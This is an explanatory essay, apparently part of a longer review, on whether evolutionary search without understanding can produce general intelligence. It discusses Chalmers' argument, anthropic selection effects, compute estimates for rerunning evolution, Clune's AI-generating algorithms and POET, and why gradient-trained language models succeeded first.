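Comparing agents across the population seems to matter more than how much information the diagnosing model receives. When Yan and colleagues gave that model a separate summary of every agent's attempt, the best search score stayed between 90% and 93.3%, about the same as with information on the parents alone. Versions that received a finding about the population as a whole reached 98.3% to 100%. The full method also used 36% fewer tokens than Group-Evolving Agents on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, largely because its agents finished their tasks in fewer steps.

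None of these experiments shows that the records must come from a population. ELITE, which keeps a single lineage, also did well by combining the work of seven children in each generation. A single system that tried many changes to itself and kept careful records might learn as much, but the three groups didn't test that.

They also avoided the obstacle that mattered most in the 2008 debate. Each run had one owner, and every agent could read the others' code and logs with almost no effort. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to groups, because these agents can pass on complete records, while human scientists have to summarise in words. It also comes close to meeting Hanson's condition for one project to pull ahead alone, that sharing inside the project be vastly easier than sharing with the outside world.

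So far, though, outside groups have kept up. Each of the three systems builds on one that a different group published, and the researchers work in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. It was also people who decided that the agents should read each other's records.

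## Whether selection without understanding can produce general problem-solving

Without any understanding to guide it, biological evolution produced people, who can solve problems of almost any kind. This is the main reason to think that selection alone could produce general problem-solving in machines. In every successful artificial search, however, people have supplied understanding by choosing the score, the building blocks or the language model that writes the variants.

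Even if selection without understanding can produce general problem-solving, the search might need more computation than anyone could ever carry out. If someone did run it successfully, it would still be an open question whether the resulting machine understood anything. People often conflate these three issues when arguing about evolved intelligence, but the evidence on each is quite different.

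### The argument from human evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short version of the argument. With its hidden steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, with no foresight and no earlier intelligence to guide it.
2. So a process of variation and selection can produce general intelligence without extraordinary luck.
3. If such a process can do this, engineers can do it too, by repeating the process on computers or by finding a shorter way.
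4. So engineers can build machines with general intelligence.

Chalmers reasons that because evolution needed no "antecedent intelligence or forethought", people, who have both, should reach the same result much faster. He expects this to happen within centuries.

Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what such processes produce. Termites build elaborate mounds, although no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett saw the same pattern in Turing's computing machines, which do arithmetic correctly without knowing what arithmetic is. In his view, understanding came late and grew out of simpler skills, although people usually assume that skill must come from understanding.

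Chalmers also argues that an evolutionary method could go beyond the human level, because anyone who had evolved a machine of human ability could improve the search and run it for longer. Some other ways of making intelligence are harder to extend. A more exact copy of a human brain, for instance, is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers allows that humans might be at a peak from which no easy path leads higher, but he finds this implausible. A longer search would also need a test that kept getting harder, as it did for living things because their rivals and prey were evolving too.

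The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that premise 3 can mean two things. It can mean that engineers will find some method, perhaps nothing like evolution, because a problem that a blind process solved can't be extremely hard. The history of life offers no evidence for that confidence in engineers. Or it can mean that engineers will run evolution itself on very fast computers, which requires an estimate of how much computation this would take. Both readings depend on premise 2.

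### What our own existence can show

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody can observe that intelligence failed to evolve on their own planet.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading proposals using an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. Each is alone in a numbered room, and one of them learns that her room number is between 1 and 10.

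Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone has a number that low after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before she looks at the number, and the low number then brings the odds back to even.

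This disagreement greatly affects estimates of how hard it was for people to evolve. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that people evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, because every observer would find that they had evolved either way. Under self-indication, easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ version, because it would produce that many more observers like us. Even if biological evidence favoured the hard version by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be far more likely. Self-indication is a poor basis for the argument because it settles a biological question almost regardless of the biological evidence, so the evidence under self-sampling deserves more attention.

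That evidence has to come from things observers were not bound to find. Our own ancestors had to evolve complex brains for us to be able to ask the question, but octopuses did not have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and can remember, signal visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, makes it unlikely that memory, learning and tool use needed extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed.

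They provide much less evidence about what came before and after. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to produce. The shared ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible, as the ancestor of all animals with eyes already had the light-sensitive proteins that every kind of eye uses. No second species has reached the human level from a separate starting point. That may be because humans took over the role first, or because the last steps are hard. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

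The physicist Brandon Carter observed that intelligence took most of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. Nothing obvious links the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, people would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

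The same timing limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Suppose evolution had to pass *n* hard steps in order, each normally taking longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ, so if there are many hard steps, the rare successes come close to the deadline. But the Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. By the same formula, twenty steps would lower the figure to about 1%. Under this model, probably at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. However, if a poor design for a nervous system usually evolves first and occupies all the available niches, intelligence could be very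 rare without leaving any trace in the timing.

So premise 2 remains unproved, but evolution is more likely to have needed extreme luck early, for the first cells or the first neurons, than in the long development from simple brains to complex ones. This helps engineers, who can skip much of the early part. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that cells use to get energy.

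### The computation needed to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation by counting neurons, since the evaluator in such a search would presumably have to simulate brains. They started with 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron for a second takes from about one arithmetic operation in very abstract models to about 10¹⁰ in detailed ones. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time. They put the requirement at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for that year. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶.

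The low end of that range seems to be a mistake. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time, at one operation per neuron per simulated second, takes 10³⁴ operations per second, a thousand times the published minimum.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that animals with nervous systems had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²¹ alive at any time, and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10⁴ operations per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra considered this a pessimistic guide to the computation AI would need and gave it a weight of only 10%.

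By comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of that forecast. The review also reports that the computation available for training has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, it grows about 2,000-fold in six years.

| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | 10²³ |
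| Largest training runs of 2026, projected from GPT-3 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Nervous systems during evolution, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Nervous systems during evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's published range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure is about 500 trillion times the projection for 2026. On those assumptions, all the animals on Earth once performed as many operations in about 20 seconds as one of the largest training runs does in total. Closing the gap would take about 26 more years of growth at 3.6 times a year, and much of the recent growth came from companies spending more, which can't continue at that pace for decades. Better algorithms have also made training neural networks by gradient descent about three times as efficient each year, but they would not necessarily speed up an evolutionary search.

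Repeating evolution directly is therefore infeasible, but engineers would not have to copy its waste. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and it often worked against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Much of the selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could cut the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody can say which. Repeating evolution would still be infeasible with a saving of 5 orders of magnitude, but would have been feasible years ago with a saving of 25.

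The estimates may also leave out a large amount of computation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that they cover the animals' neurons but not their environment. A computer would have to simulate the weather, terrain and food that nature supplied, which could add many orders of magnitude to the computation required. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this and thought that a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably do better than an imitation of nature. Nobody has yet found such a world, so the amount of extra computation is unknown.

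Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify Sempere's objection but made little headway, so they estimated an upper limit based on energy instead. They converted the sunlight that has reached the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a human brain and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, slightly below Cotra's figure. The method seems to give a much higher number. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a brain might perform 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would support more than 10⁴⁷ operations. Their draft therefore adds little support to the lower estimates.

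### AI-generating algorithms and POET

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed shortening evolution instead of repeating it. He wrote that most researchers at the time were building AI by hand, inventing dozens of separate components and assuming that somebody would eventually fit them together. He suggested building an "AI-generating algorithm", or AI-GA, that would learn as much as possible for itself. It would have to search for network designs and learning methods, and generate the environments in which its agents learn. Clune considered generating the environments the hardest and least studied part.

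He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. One reason was that learned systems had repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones, as in computer vision after 2012. Another was that evolution made this "the only approach that we are certain can work". The selection effect weakens the second reason, because our existence proves that such a process can succeed, but not that it often does.

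Clune rejects the shortcut of rewarding intelligence directly, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, the inventors of novelty search. Anyone who tried to breed intelligent life from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would fail, because every bacterium would score zero. Even a test that gave partial marks would probably reward the wrong things. Microwave ovens came from research on radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food faster would not have led to them.

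Clune also doubted that competition in a fixed world would be enough. Programs that play Go against themselves become extremely good at Go, but they will never learn to drive or write poetry that way. In nature, each new species creates opportunities for others. Cheetahs can live by eating gazelles, and microbes can live inside cheetahs. Clune wanted algorithms that would similarly keep generating new problems, and agents that could solve them.

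*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a first attempt, in which he took part. POET keeps up to 20 pairs, each with an obstacle course and a small neural network that steers a simulated two-legged robot along it. A run begins with one flat course. POET randomly changes courses on which the robot already does well, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It keeps only new courses that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current networks, and gives priority to unusual ones. It trains each network on its own course using evolution strategies. It also regularly tries the networks on each other's courses, and if one does better than a course's current network, a copy of the better network replaces it.

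These transfers could help in ways nobody had planned. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright robot back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching robot after the same amount of training. With transfers turned off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

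They also took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks on them directly. A score of 230 counted as success. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The robots learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, because a fall would have cost them 100 points. Training a robot on a series of steadily harder courses leading up to the target course often worked for the easier targets, but failed for the hard ones.

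This is good evidence that stepping stones can lie off the direct route, but the comparison favoured POET. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, so only the other methods had to reach a target set in advance. The series of harder courses got as many training steps as POET had used on the winning line of ancestors, not counting the steps it used on other branches. POET also can't aim at a chosen target, so it might never produce a robot that can complete a particular course.

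The original POET was also bound to run out of new problems. A few numbers described each course, and each number had a maximum, so the gaps could get only so wide. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) uses small neural networks to draw the terrain, which allows far more varied shapes. It also replaces the measure of novelty, which had relied on hand-chosen features such as the roughness of the ground. The new measure ranks all current and past robots by how well they do on a course, and the course counts as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. The measure doesn't depend on anything specific to obstacle courses, so it could in principle work for any kind of problem.

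POET's problems were still obstacle courses, and the robots that solved them could do nothing else. Clune later helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its coding agents are far more versatile than POET's robots, mainly because each contains a language model that others had trained.

### Why gradient training got there first

The most general problem-solvers of 2026 are language models trained by gradient descent, mostly on text that people wrote. Artificial evolution is much older, and it has produced good antennas, circuits, walking robots and short programs, but no system with comparable breadth. Even AlphaEvolve depends on a language model to write its variants. If selection without understanding were a practical route to general problem-solving, one might expect it to have produced at least a weak general system by now.

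A defender of selection can reply that this shows only which route needed less computation. Training on text starts from the results of human thought, which took biological evolution and thousands of years of culture to produce. Evolution had no such material to start from. No one has tested open-ended evolution on a comparable scale either. One POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Even if each core performed ten billion operations per second, the run used only 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 45,000 times fewer than GPT-3 needed a year later.

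The reply is right about what is possible, but a defender could use it to excuse any failure by blaming a lack of computing power. Tierra, Avida and POET also seem to have been limited by their environments, which rewarded a narrow range of abilities and would have done so on a bigger computer too. Better evidence for selection would be an environment in which agents kept gaining new kinds of ability as computation increased. Enhanced POET was a step towards this, though only within obstacle courses.

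The success of language models is weaker evidence against Clune's forecast than it might appear. He expected learning to replace hand-built parts, and it largely has. One simple training method, applied on an enormous scale, produced abilities that nobody programmed separately. But people still designed the networks and the learning method, and human writing took the place of the generated environments he thought essential. Clune also expected the manual approach to give better results in the near and middle term, so seven years is too short to refute him. Generated environments could still become important for tasks with little human data to learn from.

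Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. It only follows the local slope, and nobody plans the mechanisms that result. The success of language models therefore supports Dennett's general point that a process can produce competence without comprehending what it is doing, although the training data contained a great deal of human comprehension. It also supports the version of premise 3 in which engineers find their own method, but not the version in which they rerun evolution, and it gives them less reason to fund such a rerun.

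### Whether an evolved machine would understand

If a search produced a machine that could solve as wide a range of problems as people can, the search's lack of understanding would not show that the machine lacked it too. People understand things even though they evolved through a process that involved no understanding.

Some philosophers doubt that skilful behaviour is enough for understanding or intelligence. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies to anything a person might say. Chalmers sets these objections aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He also believes that a machine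 with the same internal computation as a brain would have the same understanding. But an evolved machine might produce the same answers through different computation, so his view doesn't settle whether it would understand them.

Dennett treated understanding as a matter of degree, built from many smaller skills. On that view, one can ask how a machine reaches its answers and how far its skill extends to new problems. Block's machine could not exist in practice. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so any real machine with that range would have to work out most of its answers rather than look them up.

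A program may be able to pass a narrow test using only stored answers. Real and colleagues' search had to score programs on many tasks to produce ones that could learn, although selection involved no more understanding with many tasks than with one.
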